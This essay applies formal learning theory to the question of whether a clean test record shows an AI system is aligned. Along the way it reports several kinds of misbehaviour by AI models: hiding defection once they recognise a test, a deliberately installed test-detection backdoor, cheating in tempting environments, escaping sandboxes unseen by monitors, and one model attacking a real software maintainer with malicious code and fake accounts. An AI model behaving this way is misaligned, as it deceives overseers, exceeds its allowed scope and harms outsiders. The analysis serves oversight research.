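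The T(2)-first rule fails because a good result at stage 2 refutes its conjecture while A and T(3) are both still possible. Stage 3 may then refute whichever of these the evaluator chooses next. The T(3)-first rule avoids this problem because a good result at stage 3 leaves only A.

Efficiency gives no reason to favour A over T(3), or the reverse. Both differ from T(1) at stage 1 and from T(2) at stage 2, and they differ from each other at stage 3. If we exchanged A and T(3), every pair of hypotheses would still differ at the same stage as before. Convergence times and retractions depend only on when the evidence separates the hypotheses, so no standard based on them favours either. If there were no highest threshold, the exchange would make a difference, because new possibilities branch off from A at every stage, but none branch off from T(3) after stage 3.

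The tie therefore exists only for someone who knows m. Schulte remarks that when the last critical time arrives, an inquirer may well start to consider the next one. Suppose an evaluator predicts T(3), sees a good stage 3, then adds T(4) to her list and predicts that instead. If she keeps doing this, she is following the distrustful rule, which never settles if the system is aligned. An evaluator who cannot exclude later thresholds should have started with the unlimited list, for which only "aligned" is efficient.

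A developer could create a real maximum by committing never to build anything beyond stage m. Thresholds above m would then make no difference to any system that will exist. But the commitment would also bring back the tie. Before testing its final and most capable system, the developer would have no efficiency-based reason to expect good behaviour rather than defection.

### More than one change of behaviour

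All the hypotheses so far allow at most one change of behaviour. Bostrom's story would contain two if testers counted the early accidents as defections. Schulte considers a riddle in which the colour of the emeralds may switch between green and blue up to n times, at any stage. Each possible stream is a separate hypothesis.

If behaviour can change at most n times, the efficient rule is to predict that the latest behaviour will continue for ever, and so to conjecture "aligned" while the record is clean. Each change refutes the current conjecture, so the rule may require n retractions. After the nth change, no further change is possible and the conjecture is certain.

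If the evaluator's first conjecture is anything other than "aligned", the worst case rises from n retractions to n+1, as in Kelly's particle example. This is because the adversary can wait for the evaluator to switch to "aligned" before using any of the n changes.

Suppose three changes are possible, and a system behaves well for three stages, defects for the next three, and behaves well at stage 7. The efficient evaluator says "aligned" after each of the first three stages and "defects from stage 4 on" after each of the next three. After one good result at stage 7, she has to say that the system will behave well from then on, although it could still relapse. As before, she has to commit this early only because speed is required. She could suspend judgement after stage 7 without adding a retraction, because the good result has already refuted her previous conjecture.

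Kelly devised a harder riddle, called Hypergrue, in which a first change at stage t can be followed by at most t more, so the later the first change, the more can follow. A system that first defects at stage 100, for example, can change its behaviour up to a hundred more times. Something similar could be true of AI, since a system that behaves well until it is very capable may then have more ways to regain people's trust and defect again.

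Predicting that the latest behaviour will continue is still reliable in Hypergrue, because every stream contains only finitely many changes. If the first change comes at stage t, this rule retracts at most t+1 times. But the first change can come arbitrarily late, so no finite limit on the rule's retractions holds for all streams. Schulte proved that the same is true of every other reliable method. They therefore all have the same worst case, and the minimax criterion cannot be used to choose among them.

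### Counting retractions with feathers

Schulte proves results like this with structures called *feathers*, which he takes from Kelly's 1996 book. Let K be the set of possible streams and H the hypothesis that an evaluator conjectures first. The definition has two parts:

- K is a 0-feather for H if H is false on some stream in K.
- K is an (n+1)-feather for H if K contains a stream on which H is false and another hypothesis, H′, is true, and if at every stage of that stream the streams that are still possible form an n-feather for H′.

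If K is an n-feather for H, then any reliable method that starts with H can be forced to retract at least n+1 times. The adversary presents the stream on which H′ is true until the evaluator adopts H′, which forces one retraction. The adversary can then use the streams that are still possible to force the others. Conversely, Schulte's Lemma 14 shows that if K is not an n-feather for H, some reliable method starts with H and never retracts more than n times.

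In a drawing of the simplest feather, the stream for H′ is the shaft, and other possible streams branch off it at every stage as barbs. In a higher-order feather, the barbs have barbs of their own.

The basic model, with its unlimited list of thresholds, is a 0-feather for A, because A is false if some T(c) is true. It is not a 1-feather for A, because a defection at stage c rules out every alternative to T(c). But it is a 1-feather for each T(c), because an aligned system's behaviour never rules out a later defection. An evaluator who starts with A therefore needs at most one retraction, while one who starts with a threshold may need two.

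The lemma covers only evaluators who make a conjecture before seeing any evidence. By Theorem 15, which also covers those who wait, a reliable method with at most n retractions exists if and only if every possible stream has some stage at which the remaining possibilities are not an n-feather for the hypothesis that is true on that stream. In the one-shot riddle, the initial possibilities are a 0-feather for both A and T(6), so an immediate conjecture risks a retraction. By stage 6 only the true hypothesis is left, so the remaining possibilities are not a 0-feather for it. The theorem therefore implies that no retractions are necessary, and the cautious rule makes none.

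If the system in Hypergrue is aligned, then for any number n, however many good stages the evaluator has seen, the evaluator cannot rule out a first change that comes after stage n and allows more than n further changes. The remaining possibilities are therefore always an n-feather for A. Since this holds for every n, the theorem implies that no finite limit exists.

Schulte's Theorem 17 gives a corresponding count for data-minimal methods, which cannot wait. The difference between the two counts is the number of extra retractions that come from not waiting. This is one when the highest threshold is above 1, and zero in the basic model and in the riddle with n changes.

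For problems like Hypergrue, the computer scientists Freivalds and Smith introduced limits on retractions expressed in ordinal numbers, which continue counting beyond the finite numbers. The evaluator has a counter that she must lower whenever she retracts. If it starts at ω, the first ordinal after all the finite numbers, her first retraction must lower it to a finite number, which she can choose then. That number is the most further retractions she can make.

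A limit of ω is enough to solve Hypergrue, although Schulte notes that it can be solved with ω·2, which would let the evaluator choose a finite number twice. With ω, she can say "aligned" until the first change, at stage t, and then set the counter to t, which covers all the changes that might follow. This way of counting also restores the preference for "aligned" on a clean record. If she began by predicting a defection, she might have to retract and say "aligned" while still facing the whole Hypergrue problem, so her counter would have to start above ω.

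### Chart's riddle

David Chart's riddle, in which Schulte's criteria favour grue after a run of green emeralds, involves what Schulte calls "gruegr" predicates. They describe emeralds that are green up to some point, then blue for a while, and finally always green. A version for AI can use a fixed threshold, say stage 5, and admit only these hypotheses:

- A: the system behaves well at every stage.
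- T(5): the system defects from stage 5 on and never stops.
- R(r), for each r greater than 5: the system defects from stage 5 until just before stage r, then behaves well for ever.

Suppose an evaluator starts with A. A defection at stage 5 forces her to retract it. If the defections continue, she must eventually adopt T(5), or she will fail to converge when T(5) is true. The system may then return to good behaviour, which forces a second retraction.

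Suppose she starts with T(5). If the result at stage 5 is good, it proves A, and she retracts once. If the system defects at stage 5, she keeps T(5), which only a later return to good behaviour can refute. If that return happens at stage r, the record proves R(r), and she retracts T(5) in favour of it. She therefore retracts at most once in either case.

Starting with one of the R(r) hypotheses is no better than starting with A. If the system is still defecting at stage r, she has to give up R(r) and eventually adopt T(5). A later return to good behaviour would then refute T(5).

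The only data-minimal rule with the best worst case therefore predicts, after each of the first four good stages, that the system will defect at every stage from stage 5 on. An evaluator who cares only about reliability and retractions may suspend judgement until stage 5, but may not say "aligned" before then.

In this riddle, T(5) has the position that A has in the basic model, because other possible streams branch off from T(5) at every later stage, while a good result at stage 5 proves A. The simplicity ranks are therefore reversed, with T(5) at rank 1 and A at rank 0.

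This version fits Schulte's description of gruegr, since under R(r) the system behaves well, then defects for a while, then behaves well for ever. But gruegr hypotheses do not favour grue on every list that contains them. If the first defection could come at any stage, with or without a later return to good behaviour, the evaluator would face the riddle with two changes, where "aligned" is the efficient conjecture. Predicting defection loses its advantage even if stage 8 is the only threshold added, with the same later possibilities, because every data-minimal rule then needs at least two retractions in the worst case and the natural rule needs no more than two.

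The advantage also disappears if the evaluator counts only regressive retractions, in which she gives up a true conjecture for a false one. If she starts with A in Chart's riddle, she may have to retract twice, but both conjectures she gives up are false.

Chart concluded that Schulte's approach does not resolve Goodman's problem. Schulte replied that this depends on what the problem is. Traditional confirmation theory looks for a relation between a hypothesis and the evidence, but Schulte thinks that whether a conjecture is the best one also depends on the alternatives. The same four good stages can therefore make A the best conjecture on one list of alternatives and T(5) the best on another. Schulte even takes Chart's riddle as proof that his method has no bias towards green.

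Schulte did not try to solve the separate problem of which hypotheses to take seriously. He chose the hypotheses in his own riddle because they appear in Goodman's writings, not because he thought them especially simple or worth testing. Solving that problem would not make his theory unnecessary, because more than one serious hypothesis would almost always remain.

The reply succeeds as a defence of the theorems, but it helps an AI evaluator less. She has no text like Goodman's from which to take her list of kinds of treachery, and she could get "aligned", "treacherous" or a tie by changing that list.

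### Asking only whether the system will defect

In all these riddles the evaluator is trying to identify the system's whole course of behaviour. She can avoid much of this dependence by asking only whether the system will ever defect. She then knows the answer is yes once the system defects, whatever it does afterwards.

The rule that answers "no" until the first defection retracts at most once, even if every sequence of good stages and defections is possible. No data-minimal method can guarantee fewer retractions while both answers remain possible.

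An evaluator who predicts defection while the AI's record is clean can do as well as one who waits for a defection only if there is a last stage by which any first defection must come. She can then predict defection until that stage and retract once if the AI is good. Without such a stage, Kelly's argument applies, and an evaluator who predicts defection too early may have to retract twice.

The table gives the efficient answers to both questions after a few good stages, for an evaluator who has to answer immediately.

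| What the evaluator considers possible | What will the system do at every stage? | Will it ever defect? |
|---|---|---|
| A or T(6) | A or T(6) | yes or no |
| A or any threshold up to m | A or T(m) | yes or no |
| A or any threshold | A | no |
| Up to n changes, at any stages | A | no |
| Hypergrue | A, if she uses ordinal limits | no |
| Chart's riddle, with threshold 5 | T(5) | yes or no |

As long as A is among the possibilities, "no" remains an efficient answer to the second question on a clean record, whatever kinds of treachery are on the list and however plausible they are. Its efficiency is therefore not evidence that they are implausible, and it gives little reassurance about the system.

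### What could justify leaving some kinds of treachery out?

An evaluator who wants to know when a system will defect, or whether it will stop, still has to decide which hypotheses to consider. Schulte mentions several proposals for choosing them, but they help little here. Popper wanted to exclude hypotheses that no observation could contradict, but every hypothesis in these riddles conflicts with some possible test result. Simplicity ranks cannot select the list of hypotheses either, because the evaluator needs the list to work out the ranks. Kuhn thought a scientist's current paradigm determines which theories count as acceptable. In AI safety this would favour hypotheses with a single threshold, which Bostrom made prominent, but their prominence is weak evidence about how AI systems behave.

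She might also choose the restrictions that make her question answerable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pivotal background assumptions in many fields are the ones that make reliable inquiry feasible. For example, assuming that a system can change its behaviour at most three times would let her limit her retractions to three, but that convenience is no reason to believe the assumption.

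Facts about the system would be a better reason to limit the hypotheses considered. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* defends a "material theory of induction", which holds that facts particular to each domain determine which inductive inferences are good, and that no universal system of rules can combine them. A researcher who has deliberately trained a model to misbehave in response to one known cue has such facts, and may be justified in considering only two hypotheses about what the cue will do. For an ordinary model, an evaluator would need to know what its training produced and how this would affect its behaviour at higher capability levels. Nobody yet knows enough to name a last possible threshold or a maximum number of changes.

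One objection is that people learn such facts by induction too, so each justification requires another. The philosopher Norton, who developed the material theory, replies that even if the theory fails to stop this regress, it does no worse than any other account of induction. He also thinks the problem arises only if we justify inductive inferences by general rules, which then need further rules to justify them.

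Neth argues in *Random Emeralds* that "all emeralds are grue" deserves a low probability before any evidence comes in, provided that we are in the best case for inductive reasoning, where we sample emeralds at random and whether an emerald is green is probabilistically independent of when we observe it. AI evaluators do not sample at random, because they test weaker systems before stronger ones. Applied to AI, the second condition would require good behaviour to be independent of the capability stage at which testers observe it, but under the treacherous hypotheses it depends on that stage.

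Howson (2011), in *No answer to Hume*, argues that formal learning theory cannot in principle answer Hume's claim that every attempt to justify induction begs the question. Howson was replying to Steel, who had used the theory to try to justify simple generalisation from instances. Whether or not Howson is right in general, a restricted list of kinds of treachery can contain an unnoticed assumption about the future. For example, "No system defects for the first time after stage 10" is a generalisation about stages that nobody has observed.

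The consequences of a mistake depend on its direction. Suppose a system will defect at stage 6, but an evaluator believes that 3 is the highest possible threshold. After three good stages, she will regard alignment as proved and may stop testing. If she had included every threshold, she might also have said "aligned" after the same three stages, but she would have known that this was a conjecture and had a reason to continue testing.

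Allowing every possible sequence of good stages and defections also creates a problem, because no method can then reliably identify the system's exact course of behaviour. An evaluator who asks only whether the system will ever defect does not have to exclude any sequence, but she still has to assume that any defection will appear in her record.

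## What if a system behaves differently when it is tested?

The results on convergence and retractions assume that any defection enters the record, just as Schulte's results concern only examined emeralds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows for non-black ravens that are never seen, since "all ravens are black" would still get the observations right. That may be enough for an ornithologist, but developers test an AI to learn how it will behave when they are not testing it.

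### Two systems with the same record

Suppose a system behaves well whenever testers are watching but, from stage 4 on, defects whenever they are not. Call this the concealed hypothesis. The testers will record "good" at every stage, however long they test, just as they would for an aligned system. The concealed hypothesis and the hypothesis that the system is aligned are therefore *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same result for every observation the testers could make.

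No method can separate the aligned system from the concealed one, even in the limit. Both produce the same record, and a method's conjectures depend only on the record, so they are the same for both systems. If the method settles on either "aligned" or "concealed", it will be permanently wrong about one of the systems.

This problem is harder than the ordinary problem of induction. T(500) matches A for 499 stages, but stage 500 separates them, and every other threshold also has a stage that separates it from A. In the number-line picture of the basic model, the concealed hypothesis shares A's position at 0, so no measurement can distinguish the two. Speed, retractions and simplicity ranks don't help either, because they all depend on when the evidence separates the hypotheses, and here it never does.

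Observational equivalence is hard to satisfy because observation includes user complaints, the logs engineers read and news of accidents, as well as formal tests. Suppose a system keeps defecting in real use, and each defection has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered. After 5,000 defections, the chance that none has been discovered is below 1%. To stay concealed for ever, a system would have to defect only where nobody can find out, or stop people from acting on what they find.

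### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes the problem in statistical terms. An evaluator gives an AI inputs, the AI responds to each with an action, and the sequence of inputs and actions is called a *history*. A test can produce only a finite set of histories, H_E. An alignment hypothesis, θ, specifies how the AI would respond after any history, given a signal z that represents whatever the AI can detect about its circumstances.

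An AI is *evaluation-aware*, in this framework, if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries any information about whether a test is under way. An AI can meet this definition without understanding that it is in a test, for example if its behaviour depends on a formatting quirk that is common in tests. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this kind of fragility from strategic dependence, where the AI uses the signal to pursue different objectives in different settings. The theorem covers both, since they look the same during the test.

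Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the AI's behaviour depends on z.
3. At least two hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on H_E but differ on other histories.

It follows that no test restricted to H_E can distinguish θ from θ′.

The proof calculates how probable each history is during the test. For a given signal z, this is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the probabilities of the AI's responses:

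P(history | z) = P(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁, z) · P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂, z) · …

Here the o's are inputs, the a's are actions, and π gives the probability of each action. Averaging over the signals that can occur in a test gives the overall probability of the history. Only the π terms could differ between θ and θ′, and the third assumption makes them equal. Every history therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does every data set or score built from the histories. An evaluator who uses the data to guess between θ and θ′ does no better than one who ignores it.

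The third assumption already contains most of this result. Once two hypotheses agree on everything the test can produce, the only step left in the proof is that the same responses give the same data. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this, calling the theorem illustrative and denying that it is a universal impossibility result.

The proof does not need the second assumption. A and T(6) agree on stages 1 to 5 and differ at stage 6, so the conclusion holds for them when a test covers only the first five stages, even though neither hypothesis involves any sensitivity to tests. The theorem therefore also applies to ordinary induction, where the evaluator can separate this pair by testing stage 6.

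Santos-Grueiro argues that more data from the same test would not help, and that a larger test would still leave some hypotheses indistinguishable. Both claims are right, but the larger test may leave a different pair of hypotheses indistinguishable. Evaluation awareness matters because it can keep the same pair indistinguishable under every test, because each new situation the testers add may come with a signal that marks it as a test.

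### How far can behaviour in tests and in use differ?

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on the difference, which is more useful to an evaluator than the theorem. Let V be the total variation distance between the AI's behaviour in tests and in deployment. This is the largest difference between the probability of any event in one setting and its probability in the other. Let I be the information that the AI has about which setting it is in, measured in nats (a bit is about 0.69 nats). Then:

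V ≤ √(2I)

The derivation assumes that tests and deployment are equally likely. The AI's action can depend on the setting only through what the AI can detect about it, so the action carries at most I nats of information about the setting. Because the two settings are equally likely, the information the action carries equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart the distributions of actions in tests and in deployment are. This divergence is always at least V²/2, so V²/2 is at most I, which gives the bound.

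If I is 0.02, V is at most √0.04, or 0.2. An action that the AI takes in 1% of tests could then occur in up to 21% of real uses.

An AI whose only clue is a guess that is right 60% of the time has about 0.02 nats of information about whether it is being tested. If it defected whenever it guessed "deployment", it would defect in 60% of real uses and 40% of tests, a difference of exactly 0.2. No tester would miss defection in 40% of tests, however, and the AI would need more information to keep the same difference without ever defecting in tests. Calculating the divergence directly shows that with 0.02 nats, an AI that never defects in tests can defect in at most about 6% of real uses. It could do so by defecting only when it sees a sign that never occurs in tests and occurs in about 6% of real uses.

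Even 6% is far too high for a serious defection. To guarantee a difference of no more than one in 10,000, the evaluator would need I to be at most five billionths of a nat. The bound is uninformative once I reaches half a nat, because a difference in probability can never exceed 1. For an AI that always knows which setting it is in, I is 0.69 nats.

The formula assumes that tests and real uses are equally likely, which is easy to overlook. If only one interaction in a thousand is a test, even an AI that recognises every test has less than 0.008 nats of information about its setting, because the setting was nearly certain already. The formula would then give 0.13, although the AI could behave completely differently in tests. An evaluator therefore has to calculate I as if tests and real uses were equally common.

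Estimating I is also hard. Researchers can train a classifier to tell test transcripts from real ones. If it succeeds, the transcripts contain information that the AI could also use, but if it fails, the AI may still have noticed a difference that the classifier missed.

### A language model with a built-in switch

Santos-Grueiro first illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One version of the agent always tries to avoid the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects enough guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. Each version was run 100,000 times in each setting. In tests, the safe agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the switching agent in 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

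The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned it for 300 to 600 steps, which one ordinary graphics card can handle. Each prompt in the training data appeared with two system messages, the instructions that come before a user's request. The model learned to respond with a label meaning "refuse" when the system message signalled an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when it signalled deployment. It output only these labels, so the experiment involved no harmful text.

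On prompts outside the training data, the model gave the intended label every time under both original messages. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the messages while keeping their meaning. The table shows what the model did in 2,880 trials.

| Meaning of the reworded message | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Only 459 responses (15.9%) were as intended. The model refused about as often when the message meant "deployment" as when it meant "evaluation", so the switch depended on the original wording rather than the meaning of the messages.

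Santos-Grueiro subtracts 15.9% from the original 100% and interprets the 84-percentage-point gap as the share of cases where the model selected a different policy. This interpretation is too strong, because the model gave no valid label in two thirds of the trials, which looks more like confusion than a choice of policy.

The experiment shows that a modification that takes few resources can give a model a switch that a standard test would never reveal. Rewording the evaluation message 1,440 times did not produce a single "comply", although an attentive tester would have noticed from the many invalid responses that something was odd. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a switch, since Santos-Grueiro put this one in deliberately and presents it only as proof that one can exist.

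### Do current models recognise tests?

To meet the condition in practice, a model has to recognise tests and behave differently when it does. The evidence for recognition is strong. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

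The 96% figure does not by itself show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, because the model might raise the possibility of being tested just as often in real use. Checking this requires a figure for deployment, and few are available. OpenAI has reported that one of its models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, but this was a different model and a somewhat different measure.

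Models may also recognise tests without writing anything about it. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internals of a Mythos model found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its written reasoning. Anthropic now scores transcripts of its audits for this, using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 32% of the Opus 5 transcripts reached the level at which test recognition appears to shape a substantive choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

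Experiments that change only what a model is told give better evidence about the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work, but it is the kind of dependence that Santos-Grueiro's framework describes.

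Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two OpenAI researchers, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned both a test and its subject.

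So a test can make a model look either worse or better than it is. Neither result comes close to fitting the concealed hypothesis, which requires a model to behave perfectly whenever anyone is watching. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7% of the runs where it had been warned.

### The July 2026 incident

A serious defection by a current model happened during a test with real internet access. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model instead targeted a real software maintainer unconnected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations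 in nine of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They returned the model to a point just before the attack, in a simulation without internet access, and edited its summary of earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. When asked after about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even after 16 edits, it went ahead with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it went ahead in three runs out of 25.

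An evaluator who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have recorded "good" at a stage where it defected when it acted. The model behaved differently when asked about an attack than when it was in the middle of one, and it need not have suspected a test to do so.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation it gave in its reasoning.

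| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
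| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

The Anthropic models that came after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they also suspected much more often than it did that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment in 45% of its answers. The decline in attacks could mean that the newer models are better behaved or that they are better at recognising this kind of test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. More runs of the same scenarios would not show which explanation is right, because the newer models would be expected to keep behaving well in them under either one.

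GPT-5.5 also had a rate of zero, but mainly because it ran into practical obstacles. The two later OpenAI models attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. This pattern resembles a threshold hypothesis, in which a model behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise. However, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have in a setting it treated as real.

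Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting attacks by a model that believes its targets are simulated, because Mythos 5 had used the same belief, on poor grounds, to justify attacking a real person. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the evidence from a clean result more than the evidence from a defection. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, but a defection still shows that it will defect in some circumstances, and the model may misjudge when those circumstances hold.

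### Tests that a system cannot recognise

Santos-Grueiro concludes that restoring verifiability would require information beyond the AI's inputs and outputs. The bound suggests an exception when the AI has no information about whether it is in a test. I and V are then both zero, so the AI's behaviour has the same distribution in tests as in use. A concealed defector could not exist in this case, because it could not tell when to conceal its defection.

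OpenAI has tried to address this with a method called deployment simulation. According to TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026), OpenAI samples real conversations with models already in use and has an unreleased model respond in them. Because the situations look natural, the new model is less likely to detect that it is being tested.

This is easier for conversations than for agents. An agent uses tools, and testers who want to prevent real harm have to fake the tools' results. GPT-6 Astra nearly always suspected that the results were fake. The recorded conversations also come from less capable models, and people may give a stronger model different tasks and more access. Some situations are very hard to stage convincingly, such as one in which an AI really could take control of its developer's computers.

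Testers would also need to know that I stays close to zero as systems become more capable. A stage-6 system may recognise a test that a stage-5 system cannot. The claim that no system can recognise the tests is a generalisation over capability stages, so it is open to the same doubts as A.

Another approach is to check real use at random. An AI that cannot tell which interactions people will check has to defect equally often in checked and unchecked ones. If it defects in one interaction in 10,000, checking about 30,000 gives a 95% chance of including at least one defection. The aligned and concealed hypotheses then predict different records, so the problem is again one of ordinary induction. However, the defections happen in the real world, where the first one may be a disaster.

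Checkers must also be able to recognise a defection when they see one. 凤凰网 describes an experiment in which UK AISI researchers had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor reviewed their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, even though the researchers had turned off its safeguards. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

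### Evidence from inside the system

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to work out the structure of the mind from behaviour. Researchers in one tradition describe the mind as a set of fairly independent modules that pass information to one another. For example, one module might analyse the sounds of a spoken word and pass the result to another that looks the word up. These researchers infer how the modules are arranged by comparing the abilities of healthy people with those of people with brain damage.

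In 1994 Clark Glymour asked whether any method is guaranteed to find the true arrangement, given unlimited evidence of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that no method is guaranteed to succeed for some arrangements, because no amount of evidence about stimulus and response can distinguish them. For example, suppose repeating a word depends on one module in one theory and on two modules in sequence in another. If damage to any module on the path destroys the ability, both theories predict that some patients can repeat words and others cannot, so examining more patients would never show which theory is true.

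Jeffrey Bub replied that the problem can be solved under certain restrictive assumptions about how modules connect. A reliable method can then identify the structure of a normal mind from a complete set of behavioural observations. Roughly, the method chooses an arrangement that allows a minimal set of paths between modules, meaning that no other candidate's paths are a proper subset of its own.

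Glymour also examined how much richer evidence would help. Suppose one patient understands spoken words but not written ones. Reading might use a separate path from listening, or it might use everything listening uses plus one more module. A second patient who understands written words but not spoken ones rules out the extra-module theory, because under that theory damage that destroyed listening would have destroyed reading too. Neuropsychologists call such a pair a double dissociation.

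An evaluator who assumes that a system cannot recognise her tests is following Bub, who also ruled out the troublesome hypotheses by assumption. Researchers who examine a model's internals are following Glymour. They have an advantage over neuropsychologists because they can read or alter any part of a network and repeat the experiment, while neuropsychologists have to study whatever injuries their patients have.

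Suppose researchers find the internal activity that represents "this is a test" and suppress it during a test. An aligned system should still behave well, but a concealed defector should start to defect because it no longer detects a reason to hide. Their test records should then differ, whereas without the suppression they would be the same.

This inference depends on three assumptions. First, the researchers have found everything that carries the information, since a second representation elsewhere in the network could sustain the concealment. Second, suppressing the activity leaves the rest of the system intact. Otherwise an aligned system might misbehave because it is damaged, or a misaligned one might become too confused to defect. Third, developers have not repeatedly adjusted the model until its internal readings looked good, because the readings might then no longer reflect what drives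 its behaviour.

A model's written reasoning is not internal evidence in this sense, because the model produces it as output. UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Recent models also need to write less down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning and considered it crucial to understanding the July incident, but acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify it.

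Interpreting internal activity also involves induction. A pattern that has meant "this is a test" in every model up to stage 5 may mean something else at stage 6. Researchers can at least check their tools on models whose hidden behaviour they know, such as one in which they have installed a switch like Santos-Grueiro's. They will see if the tools fail there, but success is harder to interpret, because a switch that arises in ordinary training may look quite different inside the network from an installed one.

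## How much should a clean record raise the probability of alignment?

People rely on bridges and medicines without proof that they are safe, because they think failure is unlikely. An evaluator could rely on an AI for the same reason. A clean record cannot prove alignment, but it might make alignment very probable. That probability depends heavily on when the evaluator expected a treacherous system to defect.

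### Ten good stages, three answers

Assume the basic model and a record that includes every defection. Let p be the evaluator's probability of alignment before testing, and let L(n) be the probability that a treacherous system's threshold is later than stage n.

A record of n good stages can come about in two ways. Either the system is aligned, which has probability p, or it is treacherous with a threshold later than n, which has probability (1 − p)L(n). By Bayes's rule, the probability of alignment given the record is p divided by the sum of the two:

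P(aligned | n good stages) = p / (p + (1 − p)L(n))

In terms of odds, n good stages multiply the odds on alignment by 1/L(n).

Suppose three evaluators all start with p = 0.5 and see the same ten good stages. They differ only in when they expect a treacherous system to defect.

| Expectation | Probability of thresholds 1, 2, 3, …, if the system is treacherous | L(10) | Probability of alignment after ten good stages | Probability of defection at stage 11 |
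|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1/1,024 | 0.999 | 1 in 2,050 |
| Long-tailed | 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … | 1/11 | 0.917 | 1 in 144 |
| Flat | 1/1,000 each, up to stage 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.503 | 1 in 1,990 |

A clean record counts against treachery only to the extent that a treacherous system would probably have defected by now. The evaluator who expected early defection has nearly ruled out treachery, while the one with the flat expectation has learned almost nothing. Bostrom's treacherous AI behaves well while it is weak, so someone who takes that scenario seriously should set L(n) close to 1 for all the weak stages and treat good behaviour during them as almost no evidence of alignment.

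The evaluators rank differently in the last two columns. The early and flat evaluators disagree enormously about alignment, but they give nearly the same probability to a defection at stage 11. The flat evaluator thinks treachery quite likely but spreads that probability over hundreds of later stages.

The probability of defection at the next stage can even rise as the clean record gets longer. Suppose an evaluator gives alignment a probability of one half, and gives T(11) and T(12) a quarter each. She expects no defection in the first ten stages and gives a one-in-four chance of one at stage 11. If stage 11 is good, the probability of alignment rises to two thirds, but the probability of a defection at stage 12 is now one third.

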